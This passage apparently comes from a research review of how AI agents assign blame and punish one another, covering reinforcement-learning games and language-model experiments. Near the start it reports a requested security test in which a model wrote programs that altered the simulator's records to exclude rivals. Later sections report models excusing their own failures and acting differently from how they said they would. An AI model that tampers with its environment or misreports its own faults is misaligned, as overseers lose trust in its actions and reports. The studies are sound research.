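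It is also unclear why the second program was peaceful. The feedback given to the model defined peace as an absence of aggressive firing and assigned higher scores for less aggression. Gallego presented the scores as information rather than as goals, but the model could easily have treated them as goals. The published results include no figures for shots or peace, so the contrast is based on reading sample programs.

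A follow-up, Gallego's *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), let another AI agent redesign the instructions, feedback and tools given to the program-writing model. In Gathering with four agents, all four runs rose to between 2.47 and 2.52 apples per step, from as low as 0.03. Gallego cautions that because one program controls every agent, this cooperation solves a joint scheduling problem. It does not show that self-interested agents would choose to cooperate.

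Both studies also used Cleanup, in which apples grow only if agents spend time clearing waste from a river. Agents can also attack each other with a separate beam, which takes 50 points from the target and removes it from the game for 25 steps, while the attacker loses 1 point. Both studies report how the agents divided the cleaning, but neither reports how often they attacked.

The clearest case of attack for gain in Cleanup came from a security test in the first study, in which Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write programs that cheated. One program altered the simulator's records to keep its rivals out of the game indefinitely. The cheating agent played against nine agents that only walked to the nearest apple and had done nothing to provoke it, and its reward rose from 17 to 103.

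## Simulated agents that can punish each other

In Gathering, firing at a rival benefited the attacker because it removed the rival from the game. In other simulated games, a hit takes points from the target and usually penalizes the attacker as well. Agents in these games need another reason to fire, and the designer usually supplies one, such as a reward for hitting rule-breakers or for agreeing with the group. Most of these experiments tested whether punishment makes groups cooperate, and only some also recorded whether the agents punished the guilty or the innocent.

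### Envy of higher earners

Economists have long argued that many people dislike unequal outcomes, even at some expense to themselves. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built this dislike into trained agents by changing the reward from which they learn:

U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

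Here r_i is the agent's own earnings, r_j is another agent's earnings, and N is the number of agents. Each sum runs over all the other agents. The α term lowers the agent's reward when others are ahead, which Hughes and colleagues loosely compare to envy. The β term lowers it when others are behind, which they compare to guilt. Because agents collect apples at different times, the formula uses running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less. Every agent can see everyone's total.

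Groups of five agents played two games in which a fine took 50 points from its target and 1 from the agent that imposed it. In Cleanup, the river-cleaning game, guilt led two of the five agents to do most of the cleaning, and the group collected far more apples. Envy did not help, because fining an idle agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, a version of the shared-orchard game, envy worked better than guilt, even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent's fines discouraged over-harvesting and the apples lasted longer, although the group lost much of its reward to fines. When the researchers delayed the envy signal, the benefit disappeared.

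Hughes and colleagues say that the envious agent fined defectors, but they give no count of who received the fines. Their theoretical argument assumes that most fines hit defectors. They reason that agents that keep away from the punisher may harvest less as a result, and that punishers avoid hitting other punishers, which might fire back. Neither reason requires the punisher to work out who damaged the orchard, and under the second, agents are spared because they might retaliate, not because they are innocent.

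An invented example shows why the assumption matters. Agent A has a recent total of 2. Agents B and C both have more, B because it stripped a patch that needed time to recover and C because apples happened to grow back quickly beside it. A's reward is adjusted only for envy, with α set to 5, the value that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results. Fining another agent takes 1 point from A and puts the target far behind A, so it no longer adds to A's envy.

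| Recent totals | A's reward if it fines nobody | If it fines B, the free-rider | If it fines C, the lucky neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| B has 6, C has 6 | −18 | −11.5 | −11.5 |
| B has 6, C has 8 | −23 | −16.5 | −11.5 |

When B and C have earned the same, A gains equally from fining either. When C has earned more through luck, A gains more by fining C, even though C did no harm. Over a longer period, A might benefit more from fining B, because keeping B away from thin patches leaves more apples for everyone. But inequity aversion was meant to help agents that struggle to learn from such delayed effects. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their agents respond to outcomes, a known weakness in games with a lot of chance.

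A smaller experiment in the same paper comes close to testing the lucky neighbour. Two agents collected apples in separate rooms, one of which started with twice as many apples as the other. The agent in the poorer room could press a button that removed the other agent's remaining apples, but it gained nothing by doing so. Envious agents pressed the button and ordinary agents did not. This looks like scapegoating if the loss is having fewer apples, because the richer agent had done nothing to create the gap. But the designers had also made envious agents lose reward when the other agent earned it, and the richer agent did cause that loss by eating apples. The poorer agent also had no one else to punish.

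One remedy is to compare what agents contribute instead of what they earn. McKee, Hughes and colleagues did this with the game Cleanup in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021). Their agents lost reward mainly for cleaning less than the group's average. Groups earned 604 points on average when agents could see everyone's contributions and 339 when they could see only those of nearby agents. Human groups playing a similar version earned 1,227 points when players were identifiable and 982 when they were anonymous.

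A record of contributions would distinguish a free-rider from a lucky agent that had done its share. But in this study, the comparison motivated agents to clean more and gave them no direct reason to punish anyone. Both the agents and the people could fine each other, but McKee and colleagues do not report whom they fined.

### Taboos and marked agents

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) counted how often agents punished the innocent. Eight agents at a time foraged for berries of 24 colours, with each berry worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating a berry of that colour, an agent began to earn only 1 point per berry. Berries grew back quickly, so the agents hardly competed for food.

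Hitting another agent cost the attacker 20 points and the target 35. The researchers trained separate populations under three sets of rules:

- **No rule:** a hit never brought the attacker any reward.
- **One taboo:** eating the poisonous berry marked an agent by changing its colour in the eyes of the others. An attacker that hit a marked agent received 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappeared.
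- **Two taboos:** eating one particular harmless berry also marked an agent, with the same consequences.

The marked agents could not see their own marks. The next table shows how the populations changed during training.

| | No rule | One taboo | Two taboos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits on unmarked agents | Fell fastest | Fell early, but some populations relapsed | Started higher, then fell and stayed low |
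| Hits on marked agents | Impossible | Rose, then fell | Rose further, then fell faster and to a lower level |
| Poisoning | Agents never learned to avoid it | Less common | Least common |

The agents first learned not to waste points on unmarked targets, and then became better at hitting marked ones. They learned to avoid the taboo berries only after punishment had become reliable. The second taboo gave them more rule-breakers to practise on early in training. It raised the group's total reward only in the middle stages, probably in part because each punishment reduced that total. A hit on a marked agent lowered it by 20 points, and a hit on an unmarked agent lowered it by 55.

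Köster and colleagues do not know why some populations with one taboo went back to hitting unmarked agents, but they note such instability is common in deep reinforcement learning. A later journal paper, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, also concludes that apparently pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and follow rules in general.

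#### Is enforcing a pointless rule scapegoating?

An agent that eats the harmless taboo berry loses 35 points when another agent attacks it, even though it has hurt nobody. The attack is instrumental, because the attacker is collecting a bounty rather than responding to a loss. It therefore fails the working test for scapegoating, though it resembles it. The attacks should stop if a designer removes the bounty and continue if the designer removes only the poison.

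Agents also attack those that ate the poisonous berry, which harms only the eater. The taboo on poison is useful because it protects agents from their own mistakes, but agents in this game never punish anyone for harming others.

These marks also differ from the labels in human scapegoating because an agent can avoid them. In the Slovak experiment, the Roma participants could not stop being Roma. If Köster and colleagues had given some agents a permanent mark from the start, with the same bounty, the others would presumably have learned to hit those agents just as readily. The targets would then have learned nothing from the punishment, because they could not have removed the mark by behaving differently.

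### Learning whom the group punishes

In the berry game, the designers decided which acts deserved punishment. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let the group decide. Each agent has a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish another agent in a given scene. It learns from a public record of every occasion on which one agent could have hit another, including those on which it held back. The agent then receives an extra internal reward:

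- +α if it hits another agent and the classifier puts the chance of group disapproval at 50 per cent or more
- −β if it hits another agent and the classifier puts that chance below 50 per cent
- 0 if it does not hit anyone

In most experiments β was twice α. The rule rewards agreement with the group, whether or not the target did any harm.

In one of the two test games, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster as its share of the field increases, so the group does best if everyone plants the same one. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn grey when it eats. Grey agents are therefore usually free-riders, although a hard-working agent that has just eaten can look like one.

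Over 20 training runs, agents with classifiers were better at settling on one colour and earned more on average than agents without them. Both groups fired about as often, so the improvement must have come from a change in when agents fired or whom they hit. Vinitsky and colleagues compared the chances of being hit for each colour and found that the classifier strengthened the pressure on agents to plant the group's main colour. These figures show whether punishment followed the group's rule, but they do not distinguish punishment from shots fired only to win a berry.

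They also do not show whether the rule was a good one. Suppose that, early in training, agents happen to hit red planters on six of every ten opportunities and green planters on four. The classifier learns to predict disapproval of red and approval of green. Agents now earn a bonus for hitting red planters and a penalty for hitting green ones, so in the next set of records they might hit red planters nine times in ten and green planters once in ten. The classifier then becomes more confident, and a chance difference becomes a rule.

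Some of the trained groups settled on blue berries, which none of the agents prefers. If an agent's colour were a fixed trait instead of a sign of its recent behaviour, the same process could teach a group to persecute a minority that had done nothing wrong.

The classifier can also go wrong after a group has learned to cooperate. Vinitsky and colleagues normally stopped training it after 50 million steps. When they let training continue in the second game, a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell. They suggest that once free-riding became rare, random shots still hit working agents, and the classifier learned from these shots to recommend punishing agents that worked. Alternatively, it may have forgotten how to recognise behaviour it no longer saw. The experiment could not establish which explanation was right.

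Training the classifier on how much each act harms others would address the problem more directly than freezing the classifier, but agents would then have to share their rewards. Vinitsky and colleagues avoided this because rewards may be private, and human participants cannot report theirs from moment to moment.

### Punishing a partner or a stranger

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, measured unjust punishment, which they define as punishing an agent that cooperated. Five agents played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. With direct punishment, each player could punish its partner after a round. With third-party punishment, two randomly chosen outsiders each decided whether to punish one of the players. The punisher could see what both players had just done. Some groups allowed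 both kinds of punishment, and some let agents choose their partners.

Each punishment cost the punisher 10 points and the target 3. A punisher that hit a defector got back 7 points in one version of the game and 12 in the other, for a net result of −3 or +2. Agents also had a public reputation score, which changed as follows:

| Action | Change in reputation |
|---|---|
| Cooperating | +1 |
| Defecting | −1 |
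| Punishing a defector | +2 |
| Punishing a cooperator | −3 |

When punishing a defector led to a net loss, no group learned to punish or to cooperate, even when agents could choose partners by reputation and so had an incentive to earn a good one. All the other results come from the version in which punishing led to a net gain.

Under direct punishment, agents frequently punished cooperators during roughly the first 140 episodes, which discouraged cooperation. They then learned that punishing defectors increased their rewards, and cooperation rose quickly from about episode 350. By the end, they almost never punished cooperators. Third-party punishment was more accurate at first and led to more cooperation, but it never eliminated unjust punishment. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest this was because defectors became rare before all the agents had learned whom to punish.

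Part of this difference may come from the measure of accuracy, which is the share of all punishments that hit defectors. This share depends on how common defectors are. Suppose agents always punish 90 per cent of defectors and 5 per cent of cooperators. If half the group cooperates, 5 per cent of punishments fall on cooperators. If 95 per cent of the group cooperates, 51 per cent do, although the agents are no worse at telling cooperators from defectors. The proportion of cooperators who get punished would be a better measure of how safe it is to cooperate.

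Punishing cooperators lowered a group's earnings, whoever did the punishing. Groups with both kinds of punishment cooperated the most but earned the least, because they had twice as many chances to punish unjustly. Groups with only direct punishment cooperated slightly less than the others and earned the most.

Earlier researchers had suggested that competition for partners might encourage unjust punishment, since an agent could make itself more attractive by damaging a rival's reputation. This simulation gave agents little opportunity to do so, because punishing a cooperator took points from it but lowered only the punisher's reputation. A system in which accusations damage the accused agent's reputation would be a harder test.

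### Penalties that pay the punisher

Punishment can become less just when it always profits the punisher. In Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien (2021), *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, each agent decides whether to cooperate and names an action to penalise, either cooperation or defection. The agent takes the penalty amount from a randomly assigned partner's score and adds it to its own only if the partner took that action.

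The test used 64 agents in a game where each cooperator pays 1 point into a shared pot, then the pot doubles and everyone gets an equal share. With a penalty of 160 points, over 90 per cent of the agents learned to cooperate. Late in training, about 50 agents cooperated and penalised defection, 10 cooperated and penalised cooperation, and 4 defected and penalised cooperation.

With random matching, these numbers imply about 13 successful penalties against cooperators in each round and 3 against defectors, so cooperators received about four in five. Cooperation survived because it was still safer than defecting. An agent that cooperated and penalised defection had a 22 per cent chance of losing 160 points in a round, and defecting would have raised that chance to 78 per cent.

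Most agents could have earned more by changing their target. Penalising cooperation would have succeeded about 94 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for penalising defection. The agents probably didn't switch because they had learned to penalise defection while it was common, and had almost stopped exploring by the time it became rare. If they had kept exploring, more of them might have learned to penalise cooperators, until cooperating no longer protected an agent from being penalised.

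One way to compare the payoffs for punishing is to calculate how sure a punisher must be that its target is guilty before punishing raises its average reward. The figures below count only immediate rewards and leave out envy.

| Experiment | Result of hitting a guilty agent | Result of hitting an innocent agent | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | −1 | −1 | Never pays |
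| Köster and colleagues, with a taboo | +15 | −20 | Over 57% |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi, smaller reward | −3 | −10 | Never pays |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi, larger reward | +2 | −10 | Over 83% |
| Schmid and colleagues | +160 | +160 | None |

Agents can learn to be careful when mistakes are penalized and they can see who is guilty, as in the berry game. Schmid and colleagues removed the penalty for mistakes, which left agents with a reason to predict their partners' actions but no reason to care whether those actions were wrong.

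### Reputation as a remedy

A reputation system can discourage unjust punishment if it rates punishers as well as their targets. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reports preliminary results for 500 Q-learning agents that play one round of the prisoner's dilemma with each randomly chosen partner. Agents can punish each other only by defecting. A central system uses one of five rules to label every agent good or bad, and each agent can see its own label and its partner's.

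| Rule | Defects against a bad agent | Defects against a good agent | Cooperates with a bad agent | Cooperates with a good agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Cooperation |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Cooperation |
| Image Score | Bad | Bad | Good | Good | Defection |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | Bad | Good | Defection |
| All Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Defection |

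Only the first two rules led to cooperation. They are also the only ones that let an agent defect against a bad partner without losing its good reputation. The other three treat this justified punishment the same as unjustified defection.

This protection depends on the labels being right. If the system mistakenly labels an innocent agent bad, both successful rules let others defect against it and still look good. Under Stern Judging, any agent that keeps cooperating with it also becomes bad. Under Simple Standing, those agents stay good, which makes the rule safer for anyone falsely accused, although Chiva Gil found that Stern Judging needs fewer discriminating agents to start a shift to cooperation. Under either rule, the accused agent can regain a good label by cooperating with a good partner. Chiva Gil plans to study gossip that may be noisy or dishonest, which would show how much harm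 false labels do.

Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, removed the central judge. Their 400 agents play the prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours on a grid, and each agent learns how to rate its neighbours as well as how to play. An agent's reputation is a running average of these ratings, from 0 to 1, and affects the reward from which it learns:

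reward = β × earnings + (1 − β) × reputation × earnings

When two agents cooperate in a game, each earns 1, and an agent that defects against a cooperator earns T. Suppose T is 1.37, the weight on reputation (β) is one half, and all four of an agent's neighbours cooperate. A cooperator earns 4, which a reputation of 0.75 reduces to 3.5. A defector earns 5.48, which a reputation of 0.1 reduces to 3.01, so the cooperator earns more after the adjustment.

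At the end of training with T at 1.37, cooperators had an average learned reputation of around 0.75, while defectors were below 0.1. With T at 1.3, 98 per cent of agents cooperated, but none did when agents could see reputations that did not affect their rewards.

The formula disadvantages victims, because a cooperator surrounded by defectors has negative earnings and a better reputation makes its loss larger. Too much conformity can also make the ratings worse. Ren and colleagues penalised agents for rating a neighbour differently from that neighbour's other neighbours. A small penalty improved cooperation, but at a T of 1.37 cooperation was worst when agreement mattered as much as the agent's own reward. Agents that care too much about agreeing may neglect their own evidence about who treated them badly, as with the classifier of Vinitsky and colleagues.

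### The missing test for attacks on bystanders

None of the studies described here compares attacks by agents that suffered a loss nobody caused with attacks by agents that did not.

The closest case is the berry game without a rule. Its agents kept eating poison throughout training, and no other agent was responsible for their losses. Yet their hits on one another faded faster than in the populations with taboos. Losses alone therefore did not produce a lasting habit of attacking others.

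This is weak evidence against frustration, for several reasons. Each hit reduced the attacker's reward by as much as five healthy berries would have added, so training would have suppressed attacks whatever first caused them. Köster and colleagues counted hits by poisoned and healthy agents together. Their agents saw only an image of the nearby squares, so a poisoned agent may have been unable to tell that it was poisoned unless it remembered what it had eaten. No particular neighbour was more likely to be present when the poison took effect, so the agents could not learn a misleading association like the one in the toxic-area example.

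A better version of the experiment would poison agents at random, let them see that they were poisoned, and record the attacker's condition at every hit. It would also have to leave out the bounty, which could make poisoned agents more aggressive without any frustration or blame. For example, suppose chasing a marked agent takes as long as eating five berries. A healthy agent would give up 20 points from berries to earn the 15-point bounty, so it should keep eating, but a poisoned agent would give up only 5 points, so it should attack.

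Finally, hitting should carry no penalty for the attacker, so that training does not suppress hits before anyone can measure them. If poisoned agents then hit their neighbours more often than healthy agents did, the next step would be to run the blame test proposed for the orchard, which has a culprit and a bystander.

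## Language models asked who is at fault

Experimenters can ask a language model who is at fault and compare its answer with what it does next. They cannot do this with an agent trained only on rewards, which has no way to explain why it fired at a neighbour. The tests below cover models ranging from small open ones to some of the strongest released in 2026. Results often differ between models, so newer ones may behave differently.

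### Sharing credit and blame with a partner

In 2026 Deng, Garg and Mobbs had 764 people play a foraging game in pairs. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to 800 agents running Meta's Llama-3.3-70B in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* A player chooses one of nine locations. Each step away from the safest location brings more food but also a greater risk of a predator attack, which causes a fixed loss. Players know the rewards but have to learn the risks by trying the locations.

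Each player forages alone for 120 rounds, then with a partner for 60. In the paired rounds, each partner chooses a location, the pair forages at the midpoint, and they share the gain or loss equally. Each player then rates its own share of the credit for a harvest, or of the blame for a capture, from 0 to 1. The prompts described the agents as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking, so that partners would disagree.

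On average, the share of the credit people claimed was 0.081 larger than the share of the blame they accepted. The gap for agents was 0.031. If everyone judged accurately, the average gap would be zero, because the partners' fair shares add up to 1 after either outcome. If one partner deserves more credit than blame, the other deserves less credit than blame by the same amount.

| Player's location | People's share of credit | People's share of blame | Agents' share of credit | Agents' share of blame |
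|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer than the partner's | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Same as the partner's | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Riskier than the partner's | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

When two people chose different locations and the predator caught them, the shares of blame they accepted added up to only 0.92 on average. Most of the gap between the credit and the blame people accepted came from cautious players, who took nearly half the credit for a harvest but less than a third of the blame for a capture. The agents' shares of blame added up to 1, and their bias came from claiming too much credit.

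The partner's position also affected people's blame more than the agents'. For each step by which a player's choice was riskier than the partner's, a person's share of the blame rose by 0.066 and an agent's by 0.036. The agents answered "half each" on 74 per cent of rounds, which leaves little room for bias of any kind, so the smaller effect doesn't make them fairer judges.

Okada and colleagues also checked whether these judgements were related to willingness to compromise, which they measured by estimating how much weight each player gave to the partner's preferred location. People who gave it more weight tended to have a smaller gap between credit and blame, with a correlation of −0.25, or −0.13 after adjusting for the distance between the partners. For the agents, the correlation was −0.15 before the adjustment and −0.04 after it, so how an agent divided the blame was almost no help in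 predicting whether it would compromise.

The contrast with people is less certain, because the difference between −0.13 and −0.04 could easily be due to chance. The agents were also generally unresponsive. People moved back about a third of a location farther after a capture than after a harvest, while the agents moved back about a twenty-fifth of a location farther. The agents' prompts told them how much risk to take, which may have fixed their choices regardless of how they judged their partners.

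### The same failure judged from two roles

People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on personal faults, a pattern known as actor-observer asymmetry. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, looked for this pattern in language models. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 accounts of failures with no clear culprit, half involving two AI agents and half involving an agent and a human user. In one account, agent A asks agent B to clean up some code, and B deletes 12 lines. A's request was vague, but B could have asked what A meant.

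Each model judged every account twice, once when told it had done the work itself and once when told it was reviewing another agent's work. Each time, it had to choose between an internal cause, meaning a fault in the agent that did the work, and an external one. In the accounts with two agents, the external cause was often the other agent's instructions. The table gives the results for those 100 accounts.

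| Model | Chose an external cause as actor | Chose an external cause as observer | Excused the agent only as actor | Excused the agent only as observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55 | 35 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 44 | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 63 | 45 | 23 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61 | 38 | 31 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65 | 39 | 29 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 68 | 47 | 25 | 4 |

Every model excused the agent more often when playing that agent, by 13 to 26 accounts in 100. If the verdicts had changed only at random, the last two columns would be about equal. The accounts have no right answer, so the test shows that the role affects the verdict but does not show which verdict is wrong.

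Models blamed a human user much less often than another agent. When GPT-5.1 was the actor, it chose an external cause in 5 of the 100 accounts with a user, compared with 55 of those with another agent. Differences between the stories may explain some of this gap, since nobody tested the same failure with both a user and an agent in the other role.

#### Training a model to check its first reaction

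To measure mistakes, Li and colleagues needed failures with a known cause. They used a system in which one component finds evidence and a second answers a question from it. The first is at fault if the necessary evidence is missing, and the second is at fault if the evidence is there but the answer is wrong. The questions came from two existing collections, one about financial reports and one about databases.

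They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to reason in three steps. They call the result ReTAS, after the steps:

1. **Thesis:** the model writes the reaction that suits its role, such as an answering agent's complaint that it lacked the right documents.
2. **Antithesis:** it checks that reaction against the evidence.
3. **Synthesis:** it decides where the fault lies, if anywhere, and chooses whether to search again, revise the answer or confirm it.

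GPT-5.1 wrote the training examples. For each question, it wrote two lines of reasoning, one that began defensively and one that began critically, and both had to reach the same verdict. The model was trained on these examples and then with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for following the format, giving the right verdict and answering the question correctly.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct verdicts, finance | Excused the agent only as actor, finance | Correct verdicts, databases | Excused the agent only as actor, databases |
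|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to take each role in turn | 50.0% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 22.2% |
| Also told to follow the three steps | 57.6% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 15.6% |
| ReTAS | 71.2% | 5.4% | 61.4% | 10.2% |

The effect of the training also extended to the ambiguous two-agent accounts, where the number that the model excused only when it was the actor fell from 29 to 11.

Some of the bias that ReTAS removed in the finance and database tests came from the instructions, because the untrained models were prompted to play a "defensive" executor and a "critical" observer. In 672 of the 1,034 database test cases, the answer was correct and nobody was at fault. If the accuracy figure for databases covers all 1,034 cases, a program that never found any fault would have scored 65 per cent, more than ReTAS did.

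The reinforcement learning stage made almost no difference to verdicts on databases, although Li and colleagues call it critical. Without it, accuracy was 61.2 per cent and the bias was 10.6 per cent. It mattered more on finance, where the bias without it was 12.4 per cent.

Better verdicts could help an agent choose a better next step, and the three steps did improve Qwen3-4B's final answers. In a simulated negotiation, a seller that used the steps made a total profit of $168, compared with $157 for one that did not reflect. When the seller and a reviewer only debated who was responsible for the last failed offer, the profit fell to $135. The differences are small and have no error margins, but arguing about fault evidently does not help by itself.

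### Past conflict and presumed malice

A model may also judge or treat another agent differently because of something that happened earlier. Jain and Kumar (2026), in *LUDOBENCH*, tested this with Ludo, a board game in which players roll a die to race four pieces home and can capture an opponent's piece by landing on it, which sends it back to its base. They showed the model 40 board positions twice each, once with a note that there had been no conflict and once with a note that an opponent had earlier captured one of the model's pieces. The position and die roll were identical in both versions, and a reference program that searched ahead for the best move always chose the same move for both.

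| Model | Moves that changed | Captures without a grudge | Captures with a grudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 33% | 68% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 20% | 73% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6% | 83% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5% | 33% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 85% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 57% | 57% |

Qwen-Plus changed its move on about 13 of the 40 boards, but the number of captures rose by only about five. Most of its changes either didn't affect the number of captures or cancelled each other out. DeepSeek-Chat changed about eight moves, for a net gain of two captures. The note clearly affected both models' choices, but calling the effect revenge would overstate it.

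The experiment also lacks a control that uses an unrelated sentence of the same length, which might have changed as many moves. In the one grudge example that Jain and Kumar print, the culprit in the note is Player 1, which appears to be the model's own side. If other boards contain the same mistake, the note may have confused the models more than it provoked them.

Twenty-six of the boards had at least three players. A researcher could adapt these to name one opponent as the culprit and let the model capture either that opponent or another. This would be the blame test suggested earlier for pigeons and orchards. Jain and Kumar do not report such a comparison.

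#### Reading motives

Language models are less inclined than people to assume bad intentions when no grudge is stated. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never happened. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. People and models rated on a six-point scale how much the doctor was motivated by duty, concern for others, self-interest or a wish to harm.

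Google's Gemma 4 12B rated the doctor's wish to harm between 0.47 and 0.97 points lower than people did, depending on what the doctor had done. When the doctor reported the fraud, four Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1) also gave lower ratings than people, by 0.08 to 1.71 points. So did five older models: GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 8B. The doctor is fictional and the true motive is unknown, so people may be too suspicious, rather than the models too generous.

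A low rating could mean that the model detects malice but has learned not to report it. To check, Wu and Shi trained a linear probe, a simple formula that uses a network's internal activity to estimate how strongly it represents a given motive. They put the probe's readings and the model's ratings on a common scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposite one.

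| Motive, when the doctor reports to the clinic | Internal reading | Rating the model gives |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |

For the two selfish or hostile motives, the readings and ratings differ by no more than chance would allow, so Gemma does not seem to detect malice and under-report it. Its ratings do exaggerate duty and concern for others. A linear probe can, however, miss information that the network stores in another form. Researchers outside Anthropic cannot run this test on the Claude models because their internal states are not public.

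Adding one sentence to a story removed most of this charity. In a similar story about an insurance employee, people named a wish to harm colleagues in 8.5 to 16.3 per cent of their written explanations, and Gemma did so in at most 1 per cent. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, Gemma named such a wish in 55 to 93 per cent. With an irrelevant sentence of the same length, about moving an armchair, the figure was 7 per cent or less.

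This result fits the Ludo test, though the tasks are very different. These models show little hostile attribution by default, but some respond strongly to a statement about past conflict. Even a false statement can have this effect, because the model usually cannot check it. This is a particular risk for agents that share work and may act on presumed hostility.

### Blame and group identity

Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, tested whether a person's identity changes how models explain success and failure. They gave Aya-Expanse-8B, Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B about 140,000 prompts in which someone with a name typical of a certain gender, race, religion or nationality did well or badly, for example in an exam. The models chose among effort, ability, the difficulty of the task and luck. The score is the total probability of the personal explanations minus that of the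 external ones:

d = (effort + ability) − (difficulty + luck)

If a model gives effort 0.4, ability 0.2, difficulty 0.3 and luck 0.1, then d is 0.2, a slight tendency to hold the person responsible.

The explanations varied with identity, most clearly between men and women in Aya. Raj and colleagues conclude that marginalised groups get less credit and more blame, but some of their results do not fit that summary. For instance, the models often attributed the failures of French, German, Japanese and Korean people to personal causes. The safest conclusion is that the models apply different standards to different groups, without a consistent ranking.

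All three models also blamed the person more for a failure when a second person had failed at the same task. If anything, a second failure is evidence that the task was hard, so the models should have blamed the person less. As with the ambiguous accounts, the prompts contain too little information to settle any individual case.

#### From one culprit to the whole group

In Raj and colleagues' tests, the models judged strangers in a sentence or two. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) gave agents a shared history, then measured how they treated one another. Eight agents, in two groups with arbitrary names, played ten rounds in which each divided points between a member of its own group and an outsider. Each agent then made separate decisions in which it could also keep points for itself. Chen ran the main tests on 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-6 Astra, and repeated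 some on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

When agents lost the points they gave away, a group name alone had little effect. Agents mostly copied what they had seen. If their group had favoured its own members, they did the same, even towards strangers who carried the group's label. This resembles Miller's idea that aggression spreads to similar targets, except that these agents withheld points instead of attacking.

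An individual's past behaviour could outweigh its group label. In one test, a member of the agent's own group had always been stingy to it, and an outsider had always been generous. Eleven of the OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, but the four smallest still favoured their own group.

Two of Chen's other tests nearly compare a culprit with a bystander. In the first, two members of the agent's group targeted it for five rounds while the rest of the group went along. On 12 of the 15 models, the agent then gave far fewer points to members who had taken no direct part. It mostly kept the points instead of giving them to outsiders. In the second, one member of the group was caught cheating. The agent then gave the cheater nothing on 14 of the 15 models, but it treated the other members almost as before.

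Blame thus spread to the group in the first test and stayed on the culprit in the second. In the first test, but not the second, the agent was itself a victim and its group had tolerated the offence. Chen's attempted repairs suggest that the group's conduct mattered more than the agent being a victim. On GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent's preference for its own group over outsiders was 2.3 points out of 10 if nobody did anything. It recovered to 6.1 after the offenders apologised, 6.9 after they returned what they had taken, and 9.3 after the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. On the stronger models, the victim still gave the offenders almost nothing.

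The other members let the mistreatment happen, so they share some responsibility for it. Cutting them off may be a harsh but reasonable response to evidence about the group. Chen did not test whether agents also withdrew from members who had objected at the time or had been absent, which would be a clearer case of scapegoating.

Group membership influenced the penalty for the same offence. GPT-4.1, o3 and several smaller models gave a cheater from their own group 1 to 4.3 points more than a cheater from the other group.

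Agents also acted differently from how they said they would. When the other group persecuted an agent and a neutral third group existed, no GPT-4.1 agent said it would leave its own group. When agents could actually leave by giving up 3 out of 10 points, all of them did.

### Apologies and the next move

An apology is a way of blaming oneself, and it usually implies a promise to behave differently. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it has either meaning for language models. The experimenters fixed the result of a round of the prisoner's dilemma in advance and told it to two copies of the same model. Each copy could apologise in up to 30 words and give a reason. Both saw the messages and then chose whether to cooperate.

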